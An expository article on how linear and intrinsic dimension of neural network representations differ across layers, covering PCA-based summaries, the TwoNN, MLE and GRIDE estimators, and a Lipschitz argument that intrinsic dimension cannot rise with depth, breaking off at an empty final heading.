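# Linear and nonlinear dimensionality of neural network representations across layers

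## What linear and intrinsic dimension each count

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, with one number for each of its units. This new list is the layer's representation of the input. It gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit, so ten thousand inputs produce a cloud of ten thousand points. The number of axes is the layer's ambient dimension.

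The cloud need not fill this space. If two units always produce the same number, the cloud has no extent in the direction in which they would differ, so one axis is redundant. The dimensionality of the representations measures how much of the space the cloud takes up, and there are two ways to define it. A linear measure counts the straight directions over which the cloud spreads. Intrinsic dimension counts the coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that carries the cloud, which may be curved. Researchers compute one number or the other at every layer and plot it from first to last as a depth profile. Many of them take a fall in the profile as a sign of compression, and some take a peak as the place where abstraction happens. Whether these interpretations hold depends first on which dimension the profile shows, since the two can differ widely and can move in opposite directions.

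In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models with 32 layers each. At every layer, these models hold a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state, for each token (roughly a word). The researchers fed in sequences of 20 tokens and kept only the hidden state at the final position, the last-token representation, because in these models only that position has access to the whole sequence. They analysed 10,000 sequences at a time, so each layer gave them a cloud of 10,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

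### Three ways to summarise a spectrum

Linear measures start from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the representations of $N$ inputs and $\bar x$ their mean. The covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{\top}$$

has as many eigenvectors as the layer has units. These are the principal components. The first points along the direction of greatest variance, the second along the direction of greatest variance among all those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component, and the eigenvalues in decreasing order make up the covariance spectrum. It helps to write $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ for the share of the total variance that the $i$-th component carries.

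If exactly $k$ eigenvalues were equal and all the others zero, nobody would dispute that the cloud has linear dimension $k$. Real spectra tail off gradually, and then someone has to decide how much a weak direction should count. The participation ratio settles this by squaring:

$$D_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio correctly equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. But a direction with 1% of the variance adds only 0.0001 to the sum in the denominator, so when a few directions hold most of the variance, the many directions with small shares hardly affect the result.

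The explained-variance count is cruder and probably more familiar. It is the smallest number $m$ of principal components whose shares add up to a stated threshold $\gamma$:

$$D_\gamma=\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\ \ge\ \gamma\Big\}.$$

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, set the threshold $\gamma$ at 99%. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, chose 95%. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a hidden state at each word, to sort texts into $N$ classes. They found that the hidden states at which such a network nearly stops changing span $N-1$ dimensions. With three classes of artificial text, the first two components held more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states. A 95% threshold therefore gives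 2 dimensions for those states, as their triangular shape also suggests, while a 99% threshold might well give more.

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, object to exactly this dependence on an arbitrary threshold. Their substitute treats the shares $p_i$ formally as probabilities, computes their Shannon entropy (the spectral entropy) and takes the exponential:

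$$D_H=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

The exponential of the entropy also equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it needs no threshold. It gives weak directions more weight than the participation ratio does. For any spectrum, the participation ratio is at most the exponential of the entropy, which is at most the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

The choice among these summaries matters because they do not always rise and fall together. Suppose spectrum A has 20 equal eigenvalues, each with 5% of the variance, and spectrum B has one eigenvalue with 50% of the variance and 100 more with 0.5% each.

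| Summary | Spectrum A | Spectrum B |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 20 | 3.96 |
| Exponential of the spectral entropy | 20 | 20 |
| 90% explained-variance count | 18 | 81 |
| 99% explained-variance count | 20 | 99 |
| Number of non-zero eigenvalues | 20 | 101 |

For B, the leading share contributes $0.5^2=0.25$ to the sum of squares and the hundred weak ones contribute $100\times0.005^2=0.0025$. The participation ratio is therefore $1/0.2525$, just under 4, even though half of the variance lies in the weak directions. Reaching 99% of the variance takes the leading component and 98 of the weak ones. The entropy is $\tfrac12\log 2+\tfrac12\log 200=\log 20$, the same as for A.

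So if one layer had spectrum A and the next had spectrum B, a researcher could correctly report that linear dimension fell to a fifth, stayed the same or grew nearly fivefold, depending on the summary used. Fukunaga and Olsen proposed counting the eigenvalues that exceed a fixed fraction of the largest one. With the fraction at 5%, this gives 20 for A and 1 for B, a fall to a twentieth. A statement about "linear dimension" is therefore incomplete without the summary used to compute it.

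Sample size also limits the measured linear dimension, because any $N$ points lie in a flat subspace of at most $N-1$ dimensions. Two points lie on a line, for example, and three lie on a plane. A researcher who records 1,000 inputs at a layer with 4,096 units will find at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues, regardless of the network.

### Coordinates on a curved surface

A circle is the simplest case in which the linear and intrinsic dimensions differ. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the angle $\theta$, locates any point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ on a circle of radius 1. Its linear dimension is 2 because the circle lies in a plane but does not fit on a straight line. Points spread evenly around it have a variance of one half along each of two perpendicular axes, so their participation ratio and the exponential of their spectral entropy are both 2.

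A sheet of paper rolled up like a Swiss roll has an intrinsic dimension of two and a linear dimension of three. Two numbers locate a point on the sheet, the distance along the spiral and the position across it, but the rolled sheet takes up three dimensions of space. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) gives a biological example, the neurons that track which way an animal's head points. As the head turns through 360 degrees, the neurons' joint activity moves around a closed loop. The loop has one intrinsic dimension, but it may twist through many dimensions of the space in which each neuron has its own axis.

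In general, a set is a $d$-dimensional manifold if the area around each point looks like flat $d$-dimensional space, as the Earth's surface looks flat from the ground, and $d is its intrinsic dimension. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other notions of dimension, which all give the same value on a smooth manifold. Most estimators are based on the idea that dimension is the rate at which the content of a region grows with its width. The box-counting dimension illustrates this. If we cover the set with boxes of side $\epsilon$, the number of boxes grows like $\epsilon^{-d}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so halving the side doubles the number of boxes for a curve and quadruples it for a surface.

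Principal component analysis can also estimate intrinsic dimension when it is applied to small regions of the data. A small enough piece of the rolled sheet is almost flat, so analyzing that piece alone gives two large eigenvalues and a third close to zero. Binnie and colleagues describe a family of such local estimators. Linear dimension describes the entire cloud at once, whereas intrinsic dimension describes a small patch of it. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, point out that the global analysis fails to estimate intrinsic dimension on curved manifolds. They also criticize the local version because it depends heavily on the choice of regions and thresholds.

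Intrinsic dimension is a property of the support of a distribution, the set from which the data come, rather than of a finite dataset. Binnie and colleagues observe that one can always thread a single curve through all the points of a dataset, so if intrinsic dimension meant the smallest number of coordinates that could label the points, it would always be one. The curve would be very contorted, and points next to each other in the cloud could lie far apart along it, but nothing in the data rules it out, because the data don't specify which points are truly neighbours. Any measurement on a network is therefore an estimate from a sample. A good estimator converges on the true intrinsic dimension as the sample grows without limit, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from a particular sample.

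Intrinsic dimension is even harder to interpret for language models, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and so finitely many representations of them. Lee and colleagues concede that the notion of an underlying manifold does not strictly apply to their data. They interpret the estimate as the dimension the method would find if the points had come from a manifold. That seems reasonable, but it requires distinguishing the estimated intrinsic dimension, which is the number a method returns from a sample, from the true one.

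An early example shows how easily linear and intrinsic dimension are confused. Levina and Bickel applied their intrinsic dimension estimator to 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 by 64 pixels, which differed only in the lighting and in the vertical and horizontal orientation of the head. As long as a picture changes smoothly with these three controls, the set of all such pictures has at most three intrinsic dimensions, however many basis images it takes to build them. The estimator returned 4.3, and the excess over 3 must be estimation error. Levina and Bickel called a value of about 4 very reasonable, arguing that the pictures are flat projections and that it takes more than one "basis" image to represent different poses. But the number of basis images describes the linear span of the pictures, not their intrinsic dimension.

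### How distances between neighbours reveal dimension

The estimators TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE recur in work on networks. All three use only the distances from each point to some of its nearest neighbours, and they rely on the manifold being nearly flat at short range, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) notes. In flat $d$-dimensional space, a ball of radius $r$ has volume $\omega_d r^d$, where $\omega_d$ is a constant. The estimators are designed to recover the exponent $d$.

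TwoNN, for "two nearest neighbours", is the simplest of the three. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derive it as follows. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a given point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbour. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has volume $v_1=\omega_d r_1^d$, and the shell between the first neighbour and the second has volume $v_2=\omega_d(r_2^d-r_1^d)$. If the points lie scattered at random with constant density $\rho$, then $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, with mean $1/\rho$. In a denser cloud both volumes shrink in the same proportion. Their ratio is therefore free of the density, and one can work out that

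$$P\!\left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}>s\right)=\frac{1}{1+s}.$$

Now let $\mu=r_2/r_1$ be the ratio of the two distances. Dividing one volume by the other gives $v_2/v_1=\mu^d-1$, and if we put this into the formula above, we get

$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}\qquad(m\ge 1).$$

The dimension is the only unknown left. On a curve, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability one half. The probability is one quarter on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. It falls because a slightly larger ball has much more volume in high dimensions, so the second neighbour is almost always only slightly farther away than the first.

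To obtain an estimate, Facco and colleagues compute $\mu$ for every point in the dataset, sort the values and write $F(\mu)$ for the fraction of points whose ratio is no larger than $\mu$. Since $1-F(\mu)$ should be close to $\mu^{-d}$, it follows that

$$-\log\big(1-F(\mu)\big)\approx d\,\log\mu,$$

and the slope of a straight line through the origin, fitted to the points on this plot, is the estimated dimension. They leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few extreme values can tilt the line. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll the method gave 2.01.

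One can also skip the plot. The logarithm of $\mu$ has mean $1/d$, so the reciprocal of the average logarithm is an estimate of $d$. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give the version that is free of bias under the model's assumptions,

$$\hat d=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i},$$

with $n$ the number of points. The formula also makes plain why high dimensions are hard. At $d=10$ the second neighbour is typically some 10% farther off than the first, at $d=100$ only about 1%, and a slight distortion of the distances then moves the estimate a long way.

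The estimator of Levina and Bickel is older and looks at $k$ neighbours of each point instead of two. Write $r_j$ for the distance to the $j$-th neighbour and hold $r_k$ fixed. If the density is constant, the $k-1$ nearer neighbours lie scattered evenly through the ball of radius $r_k$. The share of the ball's volume that lies closer to the centre than a neighbour picked at random among them, $(r_j/r_k)^d$, is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It follows that $\log(r_k/r_j)$ has mean $1/d$, the same fact as before, except that now every point supplies $k-1$ such logarithms. Their average is the reciprocal of the estimate $\hat d_k$ at the point $x$:

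$$\frac{1}{\hat d_k}=\frac{\log(r_k/r_1)+\log(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\log(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

Levina and Bickel derive this formula more formally. They treat the number of neighbours within distance $t$ of $x$ as a Poisson process, a standard model for events that occur independently of each other. New neighbours appear at a rate proportional to $d\,t^{d-1}$. They then choose the $d$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes the bias for large samples. They average the result over all points and over $k$ from 10 to 20, and for 1,000 points on a Swiss roll they get an estimate of 2.1.

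MacKay and Ghahramani later argued for averaging the reciprocals of the local estimates instead of the estimates themselves. With that correction and $k=2$, the formula becomes the number of points divided by the sum of $\log\mu_i$, which is the same as TwoNN except that TwoNN has $n-1$ in the numerator instead of $n$. Because the two methods are closely related, agreement between them on a dataset is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated methods would be. MLE stands for "maximum likelihood estimator", a general statistical method that also yields a version of TwoNN, but in the literature on networks "MLE" alone nearly always means Levina and Bickel's estimator.

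GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator of Denti and colleagues, keeps TwoNN's single ratio per point but lets the two neighbours be any pair. Choose two ranks $n_1<n_2$ and let $\mu=r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$. The volume inside the $n_1$-th neighbour, as a share of the volume inside the $n_2$-th, is $\mu^{-d}$. With $n_2-1$ points scattered evenly through the larger ball, this share follows a known law, the Beta distribution with parameters $n_1$ and $n_2-n_1$. In terms of $\mu$ the density is

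$$f(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\;\mu^{\,(n_2-1)d+1}},\qquad \mu>1,$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. No closed formula for the best $d$ exists in general, but the logarithm of the likelihood has a single peak and a computer finds it easily. For ranks 1 and 2 the density reduces to $d\,\mu^{-d-1}$ and, as *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) also sets out, the estimator to TwoNN.

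Denti and colleagues recommend $n_2=2n_1$, and Cheng and colleagues follow them, using neighbours $k$ and $2k$. Larger ranks let users vary the size of the neighbourhood, which matters because noise can inflate an estimate at short range and curvature can distort it at long range. Users look for a range of $k$ over which the estimate stays level. GRIDE makes a stronger assumption than TwoNN, because it requires the density of points to be roughly constant as far as the $n_2$-th neighbour rather than only the second.

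### Which linear number is an upper bound

A surface with $d$ intrinsic dimensions cannot fit into a flat space with fewer than $d$ dimensions. Humphries therefore describes the dimension found by linear methods as the upper limit of the intrinsic dimension, and Lee and colleagues likewise order the three from lowest to highest as intrinsic, linear and ambient dimension. This ordering is correct if linear dimension means the dimension of the full linear span, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, but it fails for every summary of linear dimension that people report in practice.

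A stretched Gaussian cloud is enough to show this. Let the cloud have ten dimensions, with a variance of 100 along one axis and a variance of 1 along each of the other nine. It has some extent in all ten directions, and no curved surface of lower dimension contains it, so its intrinsic dimension is 10. Yet the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(100+9)^2}{100^2+9}=\frac{11{,}881}{10{,}009}\approx 1.19.$$

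The example is an ordinary round cloud with one coordinate multiplied by ten. The first component carries 91.7% of the variance, so the 90% count is 1, and even the 99% count is only 9. The exponential of the spectral entropy is about 1.59. This rescaling changes all of these summaries of the spectrum but not the intrinsic dimension.

Levina and Bickel tested an estimate of intrinsic dimension based on neighbour distances, using points drawn from a five-dimensional Gaussian. They raised the correlation between its coordinates from 0 towards 1, which stretches the round cloud into a long, thin one. The estimate did not drop until the correlation was very close to 1, and then it depended on the number of points. They remark that 100 highly correlated points look like a line, whereas 2,000 fill out the space around it.

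The participation ratio is not an upper bound on intrinsic dimension, and one should expect it to fall below the TwoNN estimate for any cloud with a few dominant directions and many weak ones. Lee and colleagues found such a result for representations of grammatical text. They regarded it as a contradiction of the mathematical ordering, in which linear dimension is at least as large as intrinsic dimension, and declined to interpret the participation ratio. The result very likely arose because, as they note, the participation ratio corresponded to only 60 to 80% of the variance, too little to describe the subspace that contains the representations. The 99% variance count, which they preferred, is not a strict bound either, though it will violate the ordering less often.

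The dimension of the full span is a safe upper bound on the true intrinsic dimension, but it has little practical use. Slight noise in every direction makes every eigenvalue positive, and the span's dimension then equals the ambient dimension, or one less than the number of points if that is smaller. Estimates of intrinsic dimension can also exceed the bound. Binnie and colleagues warn that estimators based on neighbour distances generally don't account for the ambient space, so they can return values higher than the ambient dimension.

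### Confusions of name

Some apparent disagreements between papers are only differences in how they use words. The most confusing term is "embedding dimension". Cheng and colleagues, like many who work on language models, use it for the width of the hidden state, which is 4,096 in their case. Humphries, writing for neuroscientists, uses it for the number of linear dimensions that the activity occupies. For the head-direction neurons, the first usage would give the number of neurons in the recording, and the second would give the number of linear dimensions the loop occupies, which may be far smaller. Calling the first "ambient dimension" and the second "linear span" avoids the confusion.

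"Effective dimension" has a similar problem. Janik and Witaszczyk define it as the exponential of the spectral entropy, while Lee and colleagues define "linear effective dimension" as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. On spectrum B, the two measures are 20 and 99, respectively.

"Intrinsic dimension" has another meaning in research on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. There it describes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, rather than its representations. It is the smallest number of directions of change in parameter space that are enough to learn the task. Cheng and colleagues cite Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), who found that a low intrinsic dimension of the parameters makes fine-tuning easier, and they name LoRA, a widely used method that adapts a model through small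 additional matrices, as an outgrowth of this idea. A model could in principle need very few directions of change to learn a task and still have high-dimensional representations, or the reverse, because the first dimension describes a space with a point for every possible setting of the parameters and the second a space with a point for every input.

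## Mathematics: what a layer can do to each dimension

Most layers of a neural network multiply the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, then apply a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also mix information between positions in a text. These operations affect linear and intrinsic dimension differently, and most of the effects can be derived mathematically.

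### Rescaling and bending

A linear step sends a representation $x$ to $Wx+b$. Adding $b$ shifts all the points equally, so it doesn't change the shape of the cloud they form. The matrix $W$ turns the covariance matrix $C$ into $WCW^{\top}$, whose rank is at most that of $C$. A linear step can therefore reduce the number of linear dimensions the points span but never increase it, even if the next layer has ten times as many units.

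An invertible matrix can raise or lower the participation ratio. Stretching the round ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud into a long, thin one lowered the ratio from 10 to 1.19, and applying the inverse matrix raises it back to 10. Neither step loses information, because each undoes the other.

To raise the span, a layer has to bend the cloud. The usual means is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Let a single number $t$, spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, feed two units that compute $t$ and $-t$. The points $(t,-t)$ lie on a straight segment. After the rectifier, positive values of $t$ give $(t,0)$ and negative values give $(0,-t)$, so the segment has become an L. Each unit now has a variance of $5/48$ and the two have a covariance of $-3/48$. The eigenvalues are $8/48$ and $2/48$, and the participation ratio is

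$$\frac{(8+2)^2}{8^2+2^2}=\frac{100}{68}\approx 1.47,$$

up from 1. The linear span has gone from 1 to 2, while one number still locates every point, so the intrinsic dimension is still 1.

In principle, a layer can spread a one-dimensional curve over as many linear dimensions as it has units. If $k$ units switch on at $k$ different values of $t$, each unit's output has a kink where no other output has one, so no weighted sum of the other outputs can reproduce it. The curve therefore spans $k$ linear dimensions.

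The rectifier can also reduce the dimension of part of a point cloud. When it is applied to both coordinates of a round two-dimensional Gaussian centered at the origin, the quarter of the points with two positive coordinates stay where they are, the half with one negative coordinate move onto an axis, and the quarter with two negative coordinates move to the origin. The resulting cloud is two-dimensional between the positive axes, one-dimensional along them, and zero-dimensional at the origin, so a general statement about intrinsic dimension needs a pointwise definition.

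### Why the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise

The pointwise dimension is such a definition. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution of a layer's representations, and let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log\mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Data has local dimension 2 at a point if the probability inside a small ball of radius $r$ around that point shrinks like $r^2$. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) points out that TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE are all designed to estimate this local dimension, and proves that a layer cannot raise it if the layer is a Lipschitz map.

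A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$. In other words, the map may stretch distances, but never by more than a factor of $L$.

The proof is short. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of the outputs and let $y=f(x)$. Every input within $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $y$, so the output ball holds at least as much probability as the input ball:

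$$\nu(B(y,L\rho))\ \ge\ \mu(B(x,\rho)).$$

Take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. For small $\rho$ this number is negative, which reverses the inequality:

$$\frac{\log\nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)}\ \le\ \frac{\log\mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho+\log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ tends to minus infinity, so the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible and we get $d_\nu(y)\le d_\mu(x)$. Where the limits do not exist, the same argument works for the upper and lower limits separately. Applying the result to each layer in turn shows that the pointwise dimension cannot increase with depth.

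Schulte and Rügamer give the same result for the Hausdorff dimension, which describes a whole set rather than a point. It is defined by covering the set with small pieces, raising the diameter of each piece to the power $s$, and adding the results. As the covers get finer, the smallest achievable sum tends to infinity if $s$ is below the Hausdorff dimension and to zero if $s$ is above it. A Lipschitz map multiplies each diameter by at most $L$, and therefore the sum by at most $L^s$, so a sum that tended to zero still does and the dimension cannot increase. This half of the theorem is a classic result of fractal geometry, but its application to layers is new.

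If the map also never shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor, it is bi-Lipschitz. Its inverse is then Lipschitz too, so the inequality holds in both directions and the dimension stays the same. Any invertible matrix is bi-Lipschitz, but the rectifier generally is not, because it can send a whole region to one point.

The theorem requires more than continuity. A space-filling curve such as Hilbert's maps a line segment continuously onto an entire square, raising the dimension from 1 to 2. It stretches small distances by arbitrarily large factors, so it satisfies only the weaker Hölder condition, in which $\|x-y\|^{\alpha}$ replaces $\|x-y\|$, with $\alpha=1/2$. For such maps, the theorem allows the Hausdorff dimension to grow by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$, which is 2 here.

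### Which layers satisfy the condition

Nearly every standard component of a network is Lipschitz once training has fixed its weights. Schulte and Rügamer list linear and convolutional layers, ReLU and its smoother variants, pooling, normalisation layers, and residual additions, which add a layer's input back to its output. A composition of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz.

Standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes positions, is not Lipschitz over all inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. For each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from all the positions, with weights that depend on dot products between that position's vector and the others. Suppose each position holds a single number and position $i$ holds zero. All the dot products for $i$ are then zero, so every position gets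 equal weight. A slight change at $i$ shifts each weight according to the number at the corresponding position, so if those numbers are far apart, the average changes sharply. The slope of the average with respect to the number at $i$ grows with the variance of the numbers, which has no upper limit.

This difficulty does not arise for inputs of bounded size. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes self-attention as locally Lipschitz, with known bounds on $L$ that grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that assuming bounded inputs is no restriction in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. The size of $L$ does not matter for dimension, because $\log L$ drops out of the proof. The pointwise version needs only a separate constant near each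 point, because it uses shrinking balls.

Schulte and Rügamer also name some operations that jump, such as rounding to a few levels or keeping only the $k$ largest scores, and they restrict the theorem to regions where every layer is Lipschitz. The result extends to a map that is Lipschitz on each of finitely many regions and jumps only between them. The theorem covers each region, and the Hausdorff dimension of a finite union is the largest dimension among its parts, so the jumps cannot raise the dimension.

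The same reasoning applies to data that lie on several separate surfaces, so the pointwise dimension cannot rise on any of them. Brown and colleagues found evidence that photographs of different kinds of object lie on separate surfaces with different estimated dimensions.

Randomness is a more serious exception, because the theorem assumes that the same input always gives the same output. A layer that added independent noise to every unit would spread even a single point over the whole ambient space. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the dimension of noisy activity recorded from a brain.

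### A cylinder that loses one dimension and gains seven

Since bending can raise linear dimension and nothing Lipschitz can raise intrinsic dimension, the two can move apart within one layer. Let the first layer's representations be

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ z),$$

where $t$ is an angle spread evenly around the circle and $z$ varies independently of it with a variance of one half. The points lie on a cylinder. Two numbers, $t$ and $z$, locate each of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. All three coordinates have a variance of one half and no correlation with each other, which makes the participation ratio 3.

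The second layer ignores $z$ and codes the angle by five harmonics of equal strength:

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 5t,\ \sin 5t).$$

The output depends only on $t$, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The ten coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one half, so the participation ratio is 10. The map is Lipschitz, because two points on the circle a distance $\delta$ apart are at most $k\delta$ apart in the $k$-th harmonic, and therefore at most $\sqrt{1+4+9+16+25}\,\delta\approx 7.4\,\delta$ apart overall. A real network would need several rectifier layers to approximate such a map, but the approximation is mathematically possible.

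A layer can also lower the participation ratio. Multiplying the cylinder's $z$ coordinate by ten raises its variance from one half to 50, and the participation ratio falls to $51^2/(50^2+0.5)\approx 1.04$. The map is an invertible matrix, so the intrinsic dimension is still 2.

| Cloud | True intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio | Exponential of the spectral entropy | 99% explained-variance count |
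|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle coded by five harmonics | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cylinder with $z$ stretched tenfold | 2 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 2 |

The harmonic code raises every linear summary of dimension, so linear and nonlinear dimension move in opposite directions whichever summary is used. The second layer raises linear dimension even though it permanently loses $z$, so a rise in linear dimension is poor evidence that a layer has kept more information about its input.

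### Bell-shaped tuning spreads a few variables over many directions

Codes common in the brain have much the same effect as the harmonics. Many neurons respond most strongly to one preferred value of some variable, such as a direction or a place, and less and less as the variable moves away from it. A plot of the response against the variable, called the neuron's tuning curve, is then bell-shaped. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated the covariance spectrum of such populations.

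Let the variable $x$ run around a circle of length 1, and let neuron $n$ respond with $\exp(-(x-\alpha_n)^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\alpha_n$ is its preferred value and $\sigma$ the width of its tuning. If the preferred values cover the circle evenly, the covariance between two neurons depends only on the difference $\delta$ between their preferred values, and is proportional to $\exp(-\delta^2/4\sigma^2)$. Each row of the covariance matrix is then a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvalues of a matrix of this kind are the Fourier transform of a row, that is, the strengths of the waves that add up to it. For a bell-shaped row they are

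$$\lambda_p\ \propto\ e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2p^2},\qquad p=0,\pm1,\pm2,\dots$$

A narrower tuning curve takes more waves to build, and the eigenvalues fall off more slowly. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance is about $0.44/\sigma$. This is a little over 2 at $\sigma=0.2$, close to the two dimensions of a flat circle, and 22 at $\sigma=0.02$. A layer that only sharpened the tuning of its units from $\sigma=0.2$ to $\sigma=0.02$ would therefore multiply its linear dimension by ten while still encoding a single variable.

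With $D$ variables instead of one, the index $p$ becomes a point on a $D$-dimensional grid, and the eigenvalue depends only on that point's distance from the origin. Distant points have smaller eigenvalues, but there are far more of them. Most of the variance sits in a shell whose radius grows like $\sqrt{D}/\sigma$, so counting enough components means counting every grid point inside a ball of that size. The number of such points grows roughly like

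$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi D}}\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{D},$$

where $K$ is a constant. The growth is exponential in $D$ unless the tuning is so broad that every neuron responds to nearly every value. In one of De and Chaudhuri's examples, with tuning that they describe as broad, eight variables need more than 600,000 principal components to reach 95% of the variance.

The participation ratio can also be large without narrow tuning. De and Chaudhuri also consider neurons whose response is a product of separate responses to each variable, as when attention scales a visual neuron's response up or down. If the variables are independent and the neurons cover all combinations of tuning, the population's eigenvalues are all the possible products of one eigenvalue from each factor, so the participation ratios multiply. Ten variables that each give a participation ratio of 2 alone would give $2^{10}=1{,}024$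 together.

These counts are for a noiseless population with as many neurons as the code requires. A layer with 4,096 units could show at most 4,096 dimensions, not 600,000. The calculation also does not establish that any particular network uses such a code. De and Chaudhuri acknowledge that principal component analysis has often worked well on brain recordings. They suggest that simple laboratory tasks may limit the linear dimension that experimenters see, and that some regions, such as the motor cortex, may code differently. The calculation does show that one cannot, in general, infer a large number of underlying variables from a high linear dimension.

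### The argument from prediction

Although a network could have any of these geometries, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, attribute the combination of high linear dimension and low intrinsic dimension to training on prediction. A network that predicts its next observation has to represent observations that differ in many ways, which spreads the cloud over many linear directions. It also has to capture how one observation leads to the next. If a few hidden variables govern those transitions, neighbouring representations should differ mainly in these variables, which keeps the estimated intrinsic dimension low. These two demands are compatible because the first affects the cloud as a whole, while the second affects small neighbourhoods within it.

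A card game shows how the second demand works. A player moves around a grid of 25 squares, each with its own random set of five cards. A small network sees the current cards and the chosen move, and has to predict the next cards. The cards themselves give no hint of the grid. But there are two ways to arrive at the same prediction: step north from square $s$, or stay put on the square $s'$ directly north of it. The network adds a vector $w_s$ for the square to a vector $w_a$ for the move before it applies its nonlinearity. If training gives both cases the same representation, then

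$$w_{s'}-w_s=w_{\text{north}}-w_{\text{stay}}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the square, so every northward neighbour lies at the same offset. The same is true for the other directions, so the vectors for the squares form a grid. In the simulations the network learned this grid, although it could have memorised 125 unrelated answers instead, one for each pair of square and move.

The main experiment used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. A simulated agent wandered through a square room with randomly coloured walls, and five sensors reported the colour and distance of the wall ahead. Three hidden variables described the agent's state, two for position and one for heading. As the network learned to predict the next sensor readings, the participation ratio of its representations, which measures linear dimension, rose, while five estimates of intrinsic (nonlinear)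 dimension stayed level or fell. By the end, the linear dimension was about 3.5 times the nonlinear one.

Recanatesi and colleagues then trained 50 small networks to predict the next readings and 50 to reproduce the current ones. The predictive networks had the lower estimated intrinsic dimension. In another task, a network predicted the positions of an elbow and a wrist, which vary in far fewer ways than views of a coloured room. Its participation ratio also rose during training but ended lower than in the room task, as expected if the variety of the observations drives the linear expansion.

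The researchers themselves qualify the claim that prediction reduces intrinsic dimension. The same few hidden variables generate the readings whether or not the network predicts, so there is reason to expect the true intrinsic dimension to be the same. The researchers attribute the measured difference to the estimators, which return higher values when a surface is rough at the scale of the sample. On this account, prediction smooths the surface without changing its number of coordinates. This fits the card game well, where training rearranges 25 squares into an orderly grid without removing any.

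The experiments also follow one network through training, whereas a depth profile compares the layers of a trained network. The Lipschitz theorem applies only to the comparison between layers, because training changes the map itself. Lee and colleagues nevertheless apply the argument to language models. They propose that the variety of possible texts increases linear dimension, while the structure useful for prediction keeps intrinsic dimension low.

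### How far the theorem reaches

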